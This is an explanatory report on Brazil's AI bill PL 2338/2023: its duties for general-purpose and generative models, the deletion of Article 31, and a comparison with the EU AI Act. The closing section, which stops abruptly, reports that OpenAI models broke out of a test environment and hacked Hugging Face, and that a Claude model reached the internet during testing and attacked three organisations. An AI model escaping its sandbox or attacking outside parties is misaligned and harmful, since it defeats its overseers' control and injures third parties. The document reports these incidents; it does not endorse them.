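# General-purpose and generative AI in Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) and the Chamber of Deputies' special committee

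## What is Brazil's AI bill, and how did general-purpose models enter it?

PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, "bill") would create a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023. The Senate passed a heavily rewritten version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in March 2025. The bill would put duties on those who build, distribute or use AI systems, give rights to people affected by them, and set up a network of regulators. Most of its articles concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. The Senate's version also has a short section, absent from the original bill, on general-purpose and generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators.

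### Risk tiers, agents and regulators

The bill's basic approach is to regulate AI according to what people do with it. The scheme took most of its present shape in November 2024, when Eduardo Gomes, rapporteur of the Senate's temporary AI committee, submitted a full rewrite of the bill (a *substitutivo*) to the committee in his *Complementação de Voto*. A rapporteur is the legislator who writes a committee's report on a bill and proposes changes to it.

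The draft bans uses in its top category, "excessive risk". These include manipulating people into harming themselves or others, social scoring by public authorities, predicting who will commit crimes from personality or past behaviour, autonomous weapons, and live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for criminal justice and for finding victims or missing people. The next category, high risk, covers a dozen or so uses, including selecting students, screening job applicants, deciding who gets essential services, helping judges establish facts and supporting medical diagnosis. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems must test and document them and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which analyses a system's effects on fundamental rights. The people affected can demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. All other uses carry only light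 duties, but people still have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

The draft does not cover private, non-economic use by individuals, systems solely for national defence, or research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is still covered. For a company training a large model, the law would therefore apply mostly once the model is released.

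The bill places its duties on three kinds of agent. A developer builds an AI system, or commissions one, to market it or use it in a service under its own name. A distributor makes a system available for others to deploy. A deployer (*aplicador*) uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. If a bank licenses a chatbot from an AI company, the company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. But a deployer or distributor who substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, becomes a developer under the bill. Some senators tried to remove change of purpose from that rule. Gomes refused, arguing that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk, as Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) record for the committee's meeting of 5 December. It is not obvious how the rule would work for a system that has no fixed purpose.

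Enforcement falls to the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), which mainly links existing agencies. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, coordinates it. Sector regulators keep their powers over AI in their own fields, and the ANPD has full power to make rules, inspect and punish where an activity has no regulator. The SIA also includes a council for cooperation among regulators and a committee of experts and scientists. Since a general-purpose model belongs to no one sector, its developer would probably answer mainly to the ANPD. Gomes told the committee on 28 November that the authority would need investment and restructuring to take on its new tasks (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

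### A system and a model

Regulating AI by use is difficult when the same model can do many things, such as write poems and rank job applicants. The November 2024 draft therefore has separate definitions for this kind of AI.

Gomes defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model trained on large-scale databases. It can perform a wide variety of distinct tasks and serve different purposes, including ones it was not specifically developed or trained for, and developers can integrate it into other systems or applications. Generative AI is an AI *model* specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code, with varying degrees of autonomy.

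One definition describes a system and the other a model. A model is the trained network, and a system is what a company builds around it, including the interface, the filters and the connections to other software. The draft defines "AI system" but not "AI model", and it defines a developer as someone who develops a system. A firm that trains a generative model and releases it with no product around it clearly deals in generative AI but fits the definition of a developer less neatly. A later provision partly addresses this by applying the draft's heaviest duties whether the developer supplies a stand-alone model or builds it into a product. When Gomes listed his final changes for the committee on 5 December, he mentioned edits to the wording throughout the text but did not mention either definition.

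### From one paragraph to a section

A commission of jurists wrote the first version. Pacheco had set it up in February 2022 to help draft a replacement for three earlier AI bills, one of which the Chamber had already approved. The jurists heard more than seventy specialists and received 102 written submissions. They delivered their draft on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which probably explains much of what the draft left out.

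*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), which Pacheco built on the jurists' work, mentions general-purpose AI once. The bill requires every supplier to make a preliminary assessment of its system's level of risk before putting it on the market, and Article 13 requires suppliers of general-purpose systems to include in that assessment the purposes or applications indicated under the bill's list of high-risk uses. The bill does not define general-purpose AI or mention generative AI. It refers to "systemic risks" only in a list of principles, which calls for preventing and mitigating them but does not explain what they are. This original version covers only suppliers and operators, roughly the developers and deployers of later versions, and distributors were added later.

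The Senate's temporary committee began work in August 2023, and Gomes presented a preliminary text in April 2024. Reports followed in June and July, but the committee postponed its vote more than once. Brasil de Fato, a left-leaning news outlet, attributed one failed attempt to hold the vote to lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and to resistance from the right. By 28 November, Gomes counted 470 days of work, five extensions of the committee's mandate and 149 amendments.

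The draft Gomes presented that day contained a full section on general-purpose and generative AI. His covering report described "systemic risk" as a *filter*, new in this draft, for specific, additional obligations on general-purpose AI. The developer of a general-purpose or generative system first had to make a preliminary assessment of its expected levels of risk, including any potential systemic risk, which the draft defined by reference to significant effects on fundamental rights. Only if the system carried systemic risk did a longer list of requirements apply before commercial release. The same draft changed the preliminary assessment from an obligation to voluntary good practice for other AI systems, but not for general-purpose and generative ones.

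Gomes also used the filter to resist further cuts. In the days after 28 November, senators filed four amendments (Nos. 163, 164, 184 and 198) to limit the duties on general-purpose and generative AI. He rejected them all, replying that the text already made clear that the measures applied to systems with systemic risk.

Senator Alessandro Vieira's amendment No. 14, by contrast, extended Article 30's additional requirements for general-purpose systems to generative ones as well. The rapporteur, Gomes, accepted it, but accepted amendments Nos. 15 and 16 only in part. Those two led the bill to spell out the abbreviation API (the interface through which one program calls on another) and to require developers of systems with systemic risk to write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use. Gomes announced these decisions on 5 December as a correction of the record. His November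 report had listed Nos. 15 and 16 as fully accepted and No. 14 as rejected, but the November text of Article 30 already covered generative AI and included the documentation duty. The correction therefore changed the status of the amendments but not the substance of the article.

### The deal over Article 31

Unlike the rest of the November section, Article 31 applied to every developer of a generative AI system, whether or not the system posed systemic risk. Before offering the system commercially, the developer had to adopt measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. The SIA's regulators could demand proof of those measures in an administrative proceeding.

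The dispute was over "information integrity", which the draft defines as the result of an information ecosystem that provides timely, reliable, diverse and accurate information and knowledge to promote freedom of expression. Many on the right thought this would let officials police speech. Senator Marcos Rogério, the leader of the opposition, filed a group of amendments on 2 December. The cuts came through his amendment No. 153, which Gomes, a member of the same party, the PL, accepted in part.

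Gomes accepted three deletions. The first removed content recommendation by internet platforms from the list of high-risk uses. The second removed risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism as a criterion for adding new uses to that list. The third removed all of Article 31. Gomes also accepted Rogério's amendment No. 157, which added an article against readings of the law that would restrict free expression. He defended all three deletions on the ground that freedom of expression is a basic premise of any democratic society and that nobody should ever be able to use the bill against it. He also argued that the item on internet platforms was worded too generically and that this imprecision could have unwanted effects on important sectors.

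Rogério explained his position at more length before the committee voted on 5 December. He argued that integrity is a relative concept and asked who would have the power to decide what is reliable, accurate or consistent. He feared a "ministry of truth" and said he had worked hard to keep the idea out of the text. But the wording he read aloud to make his point came from Article 2 of the draft, which lists the foundations of the law, and the deal left that passage in place. An Agência Brasil report republished by Brasil de Fato confirms that the principle stayed, while the two operative provisions on information integrity, Article 31 and the high-risk criterion, were removed at the opposition's request. Gomes also kept information integrity in the rules on reporting serious incidents, rejecting another amendment on that subject.

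On the government's side, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues defended the bargain. He told Agência Brasil that the rapporteur had dropped a "somewhat confusing" provision to preserve unity, and that this did not harm the principle. Senator Humberto Costa also supported the report but thought the quarrel was artificial. He told the committee that the question was what AI makers owe a customer who asks a system for an article and gets one full of falsehoods, and that nobody was legislating about fake news or who spreads it. André Fernandes, a director of the Recife law and technology institute and a member of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, blamed the change on pressure from the rapporteur's pro-Bolsonaro base. He called it one more "dehydration" of the text, though perhaps a harmless one, since information integrity remained a foundation of the bill.

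That last hope seems too optimistic. A founding principle can guide a judge or regulator in interpreting the law, but it does not require developers to do anything before release or to produce documentation that a regulator could request. Rogério's worry had some basis, since an official reviewing a company's measures on "integrity" would have needed some view of what integrity is. But it applied to only part of the article. Neither he nor Gomes gave a reason for dropping fundamental rights and the environment, and removing only the items about information would have met their objection. Deleting the article removed the section's only requirement that developers of generative AI without systemic risk mitigate risks themselves.

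Industry had its own objections to the bill, and just before the vote Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the CNI, Google and Meta. But the committee's record links the removal of Article 31 to the dispute over speech. By 5 December, Gomes was thanking the CNI for signalling its agreement with the text.

### Passage and the road through the Chamber

The committee approved the report on 5 December by symbolic vote, a procedure for agreed texts in which nobody registers an individual vote. The plenary was to take it up the same day, but senators asked for more time to read it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana*. Several had promised to reopen the argument about information integrity on the floor, but it did not come to a vote there. The official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*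 (2023), shows that on 10 December the parties withdrew every request for a separate vote on a contested point, and Gomes recommended rejecting all remaining floor amendments. The Senate then passed the committee's version with one wording change, in Article 44. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta recorded their opposition. The Senate text thus keeps the systemic-risk filter and lacks the old Article 31.

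On 17 March 2025 the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber for review under Article 65 of the constitution. If the Chamber approves the bill unchanged, it goes to the president of the republic for signature. If the Chamber rejects it, the bill goes no further, and if the Chamber amends it, the text returns to the Senate.

In April 2025 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee to give an opinion on the bill, through Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). It replaces the several standing committees that would otherwise each examine a bill this broad. Luísa Canziani chairs it and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is its rapporteur. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled public hearings and seminars first, then a report, then debate and a vote. Ribeiro can recommend the Senate text unchanged, propose amendments to it, or offer a substitute text. He could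 restore Article 31 or remove the filter, but the Senate would also have to agree to any such change before it became law.

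## What would developers of general-purpose and generative models have to do?

The Senate's rules for these models are in a short section of the bill, Section V of Chapter IV. Article 29 requires every developer of general-purpose or generative AI to assess its system's risks. Article 30 adds requirements for systems with systemic risk. Article 32 covers cooperation with companies that build on a model, and Article 33 lets the regulator relax all of these duties. The text keeps the old numbering, with a gap where Article 31 used to be (National Congress, 2024). According to Senado Federal's log, the Senate attached this revised text to the file on 19 December 2024, nine days after the vote, and made no further change before sending the bill to the Chamber.

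### The preliminary assessment

For most AI systems, the preliminary assessment is optional. Under Article 12, a developer, distributor or deployer *may* assess a system's level of risk before selling or using it. The digital rights coalition Direitos na Rede (2025) quotes the Portuguese verb, *poderá*, and proposes rewriting the article. If a regulator later punishes a company, having done the assessment counts somewhat in its favor. The company may also get priority in conformity assessment, a check on whether a system meets the rules. In November, Gomes rejected an amendment to delete the preliminary assessment, saying the assessment was important for classifying risk, but he made it voluntary in the same report.

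Article 29 would require developers of general-purpose and generative AI to carry out a preliminary assessment of a system's risks, including systemic risk, and to keep documentation on how they developed it. In the assessment, developers would have to consider the uses they can reasonably expect and the bill's criteria for high-risk uses. A company that advertises its chatbot as a writing assistant would still have to consider whether employers will use it to screen job applicants.

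This is a self-assessment, and Article 29 does not require the developer to publish it or send it to a regulator, though developers of high-risk systems must share theirs with the sector regulator under Article 25. A sector regulator can request an assessment under Article 12, and the ANPD could presumably do the same where no sector regulator exists.

### What counts as systemic risk

That conclusion determines whether Article 30 applies. Article 4 defines systemic risk as "potential" harm from a "general-purpose and generative" AI system, where the harm would have a "significant" effect on people's individual or social fundamental rights. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), a presentation for the Chamber's committee, quotes this as the current definition. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes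 four new definitions about data but leaves this one unchanged.

Because the effects need only be "potential", a regulator could act before any harm occurs. The bill does not define a "significant" impact, however, and the "and" between "general-purpose" and "generative" is ambiguous. A program that only makes images is generative but hardly general-purpose, so a literal reading would exclude it. The Senate probably meant to cover either kind, since Gomes accepted Alessandro Vieira's amendment in order to bring generative systems into Article 30 alongside general-purpose ones.

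The definition of systemic risk also does not require harm to spread through a market, a country or a network of other systems. A model with a severe effect on the rights of one small group could qualify, while damage to a power grid would count only through its effect on rights such as life or health. Cybersecurity is covered indirectly, because Article 15 includes systemic damage to it among the criteria for adding high-risk uses, and Article 29 directs developers to consider those criteria.

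The text has no computing threshold like the EU's, no capability test, no minimum number of users and no procedure for designating a model as one with systemic risk. The developer therefore decides first whether its model poses systemic risk. The ANPD can reclassify a system under Article 12 after hearing the company, but that article concerns the bill's general risk scale, which has no category for systemic risk. A company could argue that the ANPD's power does not cover it.

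The ANPD could also try to set a threshold by regulation. Article 46 lets it issue general rules on AI, but specifically mentions binding rules only for published information, impact assessments and incident reports. CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, praises the bill's decentralised design for attending to each sector's needs and welcomes the ANPD as coordinator. The ANPD would do most of the work on general-purpose models, and the courts would probably have to settle disputes over what the definition means.

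Some senators wanted to limit the duties to high-risk systems, but Gomes rejected their four amendments, as he explained in his report of 3 December. Developers could then have consulted the list of uses that count as high-risk, but a general-purpose model can have almost any use.

### Seven requirements before release

A developer whose system carries systemic risk must meet seven requirements before making it available or putting it on the market for commercial purposes.

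| Item of Article 30 | What the developer must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| I | Describe the general-purpose model | Record |
| II | Document the tests and analyses done to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as appropriate and technically feasible | Record |
| III | Document the risks that remain after development and that it cannot mitigate | Record |
| IV | Use only lawfully collected and processed data, with adequate data governance | Limit on training data |
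| V | Publish a summary of the training data | Disclosure |
| VI | Apply standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste | Limit on design |
| VII | Write technical documentation and instructions that other developers, distributors and deployers can understand | Disclosure |

Most of these requirements concern documentation. Item II implies testing, since a company must run tests in order to document them, but the article does not specify which tests to run, who should run them or what result should stop a release. Item III allows some risks to remain. If a company finds that its model gives real help to people attacking computer networks and cannot fix this, Article 30 requires it to document the problem but still allows it to release the model. Only two items limit what the company builds, and they concern data and energy.

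The records would still be useful after an accident, because they would help show what the company knew and help a regulator investigate. But the deleted Article 31 required developers of generative AI to *mitigate* risks, and nothing in Article 30 replaces that requirement.

Article 13 imposes a stronger duty. Developers must adopt measures to prevent people from using their systems for banned purposes, such as manipulating someone into self-harm or creating child sexual abuse material. This duty applies whether or not a model has systemic risk, and it is probably the most concrete safety duty in the bill for a chatbot company. The bill does not specify how effective the measures must be.

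The ban on systems for producing child sexual abuse material became narrower during the final week of committee work. In November, Gomes described it as covering any system that made such material possible, whatever the company's intention. In his December report, it covers only systems whose *purpose* is to make it possible. An ordinary image generator that someone could misuse this way might have been banned outright under the November wording, while the Senate text requires its developer to take preventive measures.

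Article 17 is broader still, requiring developers, distributors and deployers to ensure the security of their systems and respect the rights of affected people, but it leaves the details to regulation. Senator Nelsinho Trad proposed an amendment with more specific safety and risk-mitigation measures for AI that converses with users in natural language. Gomes rejected it in November, arguing that the subject was complex and needed separate study. In December he counted it as partly accepted because he had added a clause requiring periodic reviews of the law, which Article 79 sets at every four years.

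### Cooperation, codes and waivers

Many companies will connect their own software to a model that someone else developed. Article 32 therefore requires developers who offer a model through an API, or a similar arrangement, to cooperate with the companies that build on it, to allow adequate mitigation of risks and respect for the rights in the bill. This duty lasts as long as the developer provides and supports the service, and it applies whether or not the model poses systemic risk.

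To clarify each company's responsibility, Gomes added on 5 December that developers must cooperate "to the extent of their participation", according to the Senado Federal. This protects a model provider from answering for everything its customers do. The wording could also cause disputes, because the article does not specify what the provider must hand over. For example, a customer might want test results that the provider considers trade secrets.

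Developers can write or join codes of good practice to demonstrate compliance with Article 30. The ANPD approves codes for general-purpose systems, and regulators take membership into account when they set penalties. Article 41 lets companies form self-regulatory associations that set technical criteria, as long as they follow the binding rules and competition law. Because Article 30 gives so little detail, these codes could define what counts as an adequate test. A good code could make the duties much stronger than the text of Article 30 suggests. But industry would write the first draft, and the ANPD would need enough technical staff to judge it.

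Article 33 also lets the ANPD, working with the other regulators in the SIA, simplify or waive any duty in the section according to the risk involved and the state of technology. This would be useful for small models that meet the broad definition of general-purpose AI and pose little danger. But the ANPD could also simplify or waive the preliminary assessment, which is how the developer is supposed to find out whether its model is dangerous. Article 33 does not require a public consultation before a waiver, whereas Article 16 requires public participation and an analysis of regulatory impact before regulators add a high-risk use.

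### Synthetic content and copyright

Some of the rules that matter most to generative AI are outside Section V and apply even without a finding of systemic risk. Article 19 requires an identifier in synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or significantly modified. The identifier should let people verify the content's authenticity or trace its origin and changes. The ANPD must provide a software library to help with this, ideally using an international standard. For films and other artistic works that do not risk spreading false information, credits or metadata are enough.

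Data Privacy Brasil argues that the bill lacks specific tools against AI disinformation, including mandatory labelling of content that AI has modified. That goes a bit too far, because Article 19 requires an identifier. However, the identifier doesn't have to be visible, so people may not notice it even if software can read it. The requirement also takes account of the state of technology, which matters a lot for text because people can copy the words without any metadata.

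Article 19 also does not name the company responsible. It applies when "the AI system" generates content, so the duty might fall on the model's developer, the company running the app, or both. The article might cover only high-risk systems, because it sits in a section on them, but its wording covers any system that generates synthetic content.

The copyright rules are more demanding. Under Article 62, an AI developer that uses protected works must publish a summary of them on an accessible website, subject to trade secret protection. Article 64 lets rights holders forbid the use of their works, and Article 65 requires the AI company to pay for works it uses in mining, training or development. Rights holders may negotiate individually or collectively, and may charge nothing. The price must be reasonable and proportionate, and must take into account the AI company's size and the competition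 its output creates for the original works.

The right to payment covers Brazilian and foreign rights holders domiciled in Brazil. It covers people living elsewhere only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. Research organisations, museums, archives and libraries can mine protected works without permission for non-commercial research if they have lawful access, use only what they need and do not harm the owners' interests. Under Article 63, institutions linked to a for-profit AI provider cannot use this exception, so a company could not avoid the rules by having a research institute it controls do the mining.

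### Research before release, and open models

Article 1 excludes work done before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Gomes widened this exclusion in November to make clear that the bill mainly regulates the use of AI, but he rejected amendments that would have removed the design and development stages from the law altogether. Data protection, consumer, environmental and copyright law still apply during research, and tests in real-world conditions must follow the AI bill.

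A developer will still have to keep records of its tests and data during the excluded period, and design the system to be efficient, because it cannot leave this work until just before launch. But the bill provides no supervision of a powerful model while it remains inside the company. Article 30 would not yet apply if somebody stole the model before release or if it caused harm during a closed test. An experiment that gives the model access to the live internet might count as real-world testing, but the bill does not define the term. It also does not define when a model enters "service", so a company that uses an unreleased model for its own work could argue that the exclusion still applies.

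Article 30 applies even when a developer releases its model under a free and open-source licence. But the bill's two provisions on simplified rules for "open and free standards and formats" are inconsistent. Article 1 excludes only high-risk cases from the simplified rules, while Article 73 also excludes anything covered by the section on general-purpose and generative AI.

The mismatch looks like a drafting mistake. Gomes wrote in his November report that he had moved the simplified rules to the bill's final chapter, but the text of the National Congress has them in both places. Article 73 is more specific and fits better with Article 30, so it should probably prevail. An open general-purpose model would then need a waiver under Article 33 or another ground for simplified rules, such as being a project in the public interest. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed exempting open formats from the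 law unless they were high-risk. Gomes rejected the amendment, citing the existing exclusion for research, and did not address open formats.

### Incidents, penalties and starting dates

After release, companies must report serious security incidents (Article 42). These include risks to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights or the democratic process. The authority can then order the company to reverse or limit the damage. But the duty begins only once the sector regulator has set a deadline and severity criteria. For a general-purpose model, that regulator would presumably be the ANPD.

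Under Article 50, regulators can fine a company up to 2% of its group's gross revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation. A group reaches that cap at R$2.5 billion in Brazilian revenue, so the fine would be small for the largest technology companies. Regulators can also temporarily or permanently suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, and forbid the processing of particular databases. A large provider would probably worry more about losing access to the Brazilian market than about the fine.

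The starting dates do not fit together well. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, but the general-purpose section, the ban on excessive-risk uses and most of the copyright rules would take effect after 180 days. Article 62, on disclosing protected works, would apply immediately. The penalties in Article 50 and the definition of systemic risk would take effect only after 730 days. For about eighteen months, developers would therefore have duties under Section V without facing fines under this law. They would also have to look for systemic risk before its legal definition is in force, which is strange, although a court might use the definition earlier as a guide.

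### A foreign model in Brazil

Suppose a company with no office in Brazil trains a large language model abroad. It sells Brazilian businesses access to the model through an API and also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, for anyone to download.

The research exclusion covers a company while it trains a model, but the company may still owe money to Brazilian authors whose books it used. Article 65 does not specify whether this applies to training in another country. The bill regulates AI "in Brazil" but has no clause on how far it applies abroad, and it does not require foreign developers to appoint a local representative.

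Before launching the model in Brazil, the company must carry out its preliminary assessment. If it finds systemic risk, it must meet all seven requirements of Article 30. Otherwise, those requirements do not apply unless a regulator successfully challenges the conclusion. It is less clear what applies to a model already on sale when the law takes effect, because Article 30 requires action before release and the section has no transition rule for existing products.

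If a recruitment agency in São Paulo uses the model company's API to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it under its own name, the agency becomes the developer of a high-risk system. It must test and document the tool and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, and the model company must cooperate. If the tool only puts CVs into a standard format, the exception in Article 14 for narrow procedural tasks probably applies. An employer that pastes CVs into the model company's general-purpose chatbot is a deployer, unless this counts as changing the system's purpose, which is unclear because the chatbot never had a fixed purpose.

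A developer that publishes a model's weights still has the Article 30 duties if the model has systemic risk. A website that offers the weights is probably a distributor, and a business that substantially modifies the model takes on a developer's duties. The bill does not cover someone who runs the model at home for private, non-economic purposes. It also leaves open whether the original developer shares responsibility for a modified version.

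The duty to cooperate is also hard to apply here, because it lasts while the developer provides and supports a service, and a developer that releases weights for download may do neither. Article 13 still requires measures to prevent banned uses. The company can block an API customer who tries to make abusive images or manipulate vulnerable people. It can also build safeguards into the weights before release, but a skilled user may be able to remove them. The ANPD could order the company to suspend supply, which would shut off the API in Brazil but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

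## How do these duties compare with the EU's rules for general-purpose models?

A company that sells the same model in Europe must already follow binding rules there. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

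*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, banned certain sexual-image generators and simplified paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text marks no changes to Article 51, which classifies general-purpose models, or to Article 53, which sets out their providers' basic duties.

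### Two levels of duty

The EU regulates the model itself. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can go into many different products (Future of Life Institute, *Article 3*). A model whose weights are published without a product easily fits this definition, but Brazil's definition of a developer may not cover the firm that publishes them.

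The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect authors' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template. Under Article 54, providers from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there.

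Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

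A code of practice from July 2025 turns these short articles into more detailed commitments. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models have systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

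### The computing threshold

In the EU, a systemic risk must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, losing control of autonomous models, and large-scale disinformation.

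That definition would be hard to apply to every new model from scratch, so under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a basic calculation, such as one addition or multiplication.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

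6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the presumption applies. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools (European Commission guidance).

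The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. Better training methods can produce a capable model with less computation, and a very large model may be poor at dangerous tasks. The Act directs the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but the July 2026 text still set it at 10^25 floating-point operations.

Brazil's rights-based test has no such threshold. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model decided that the model's effects on rights were minor, it could conclude that Article 30 does not apply and release the model in Brazil, but in the EU it would still have to notify the Commission and make its case. A much smaller but harmful model could count as having systemic risk in Brazil, but would probably not meet the EU's definition. Brazil's test is closer to the harm people want to prevent, but regulators could check the EU's number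 much more easily.

### The two laws side by side

The Brazilian column gives the Senate text.

| | Brazil | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Object regulated | General-purpose systems and generative models | General-purpose models |
| Trigger for added duties | Possible significant effects on fundamental rights | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Who decides | The developer first; the ANPD's power to overrule it is unclear | The Commission, after the provider's notice or on its own initiative |
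| Baseline duties | Preliminary assessment, development records, cooperation with companies using an API | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, training summary |
| Added duties | Seven requirements before release, mostly about records and data | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Open-source models | Article 30 still applies if there is systemic risk | No duty to supply the two sets of documentation, unless there is systemic risk |
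| Codes | Voluntary; the ANPD approves them and membership can reduce penalties | Voluntary; signatories can use them to show compliance |
| Penalties | Up to 2% of group revenue in Brazil, with a cap of R$50 million per violation; suspension | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on market access |
| Enforcer | Mainly the ANPD, alongside sector regulators | The Commission's AI Office |

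The clearest difference at the basic level is the training summary, which the EU requires all providers to publish, including those that release open-source models. Brazil's November 2024 draft required it only from developers of models with systemic risk, and the Senate text kept that limit. Article 62 narrows the gap by requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use, but not other material. Brazilians can also read the summaries that companies publish for the EU, so the gap matters most for models not offered there.

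For the most capable models, the difference in testing and mitigation matters more. Brazil's bill would let a developer document a danger it could not fix and release the model anyway. In the EU, the provider would also have to reduce the risk, and the Commission could challenge its measures. But the Act does not specify what level of risk is unacceptable. Under the code of practice, companies set and explain their own limits, so the AI Office still needs enough expertise to judge whether those limits are reasonable.

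Brazil's bill would be stricter in some other areas. It would require AI companies to pay many rights holders, while Article 53 requires a copyright policy. It would also require developers of models with systemic risk to apply standards that reduce energy use. The EU's documentation rules cover energy consumption but do not require providers to lower it.

Companies that adapt someone else's model could face more duties in Brazil too. They become providers under the EU rules only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Brazil's rule on substantial modification is broader. A small company that fine-tunes an open model (trains it further) for its own use might therefore have to make a preliminary assessment in Brazil, unless the ANPD waived it, but have no general-purpose duties in the EU.

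If the original developer withholds information, companies that build on its model can complain to the European Commission under Article 89, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Brazil's November draft also requires the ANPD to accept anonymous complaints, which could help a small company that depends on a model provider and does not want to accuse it openly.

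The EU's 2026 amendment also bans AI systems intended for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Brazil's Senate text has a narrower ban on child sexual abuse material and no specific ban on non-consensual intimate images of adults. CGI.br has recommended adding one, noting that women are more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes.

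### Did Brazil move away from precaution?

In his November 2024 report, Gomes described the new draft as moving away from Europe's precautionary approach. He wanted regulators to act more after problems appear (*ex post*) and much less before a product's release (*ex ante*). His main reason was that Brazilian regulators would define and update the details of the high-risk list. He cited a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, former president of the European Central Bank, for the criticism that Europe's rules were disproportionate and static.

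The claim has some support in the case of ordinary AI systems, whose preliminary assessment Gomes had just made voluntary. In the EU, a provider that thinks its system is an exception to the high-risk list must document its reasons and register the system. CGI.br notes this difference and calls Brazil's voluntary assessment contradictory, since companies need to know their level of risk before they can tell which duties apply. In *AI with Rights*, Data Privacy Brasil agrees with Gomes about the direction of the draft but sees it as a concession to industry.

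The claim is much weaker for general-purpose models. The November draft keeps their preliminary assessment compulsory, and all of Article 30's requirements apply before commercial release. In the EU, providers must also update their documentation and track serious incidents after release. Brazil has a general duty to report incidents, but almost all of its special requirements for these models apply before release. They are lighter than the EU's mainly because they demand less testing and mitigation. Article 3 also lists precaution among the draft's principles.

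When Gomes made the claim, the draft also contained Article 31, which required every developer of generative AI to mitigate foreseeable risks. Article 55 of the EU's Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. On that point, the November draft was more precautionary than the EU's Act. Gomes's description became more accurate a week later, when he agreed to delete Article 31.

The European Commission can change the computing threshold and designate individual models without a new law, so the criticism that Europe's rules are static does not fit their general-purpose chapter very well either. Brazil's bill avoids a number that could go out of date, but its regulators would have to decide case by case what "significant" means.

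### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of how far the EU's rules apply inside AI laboratories. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

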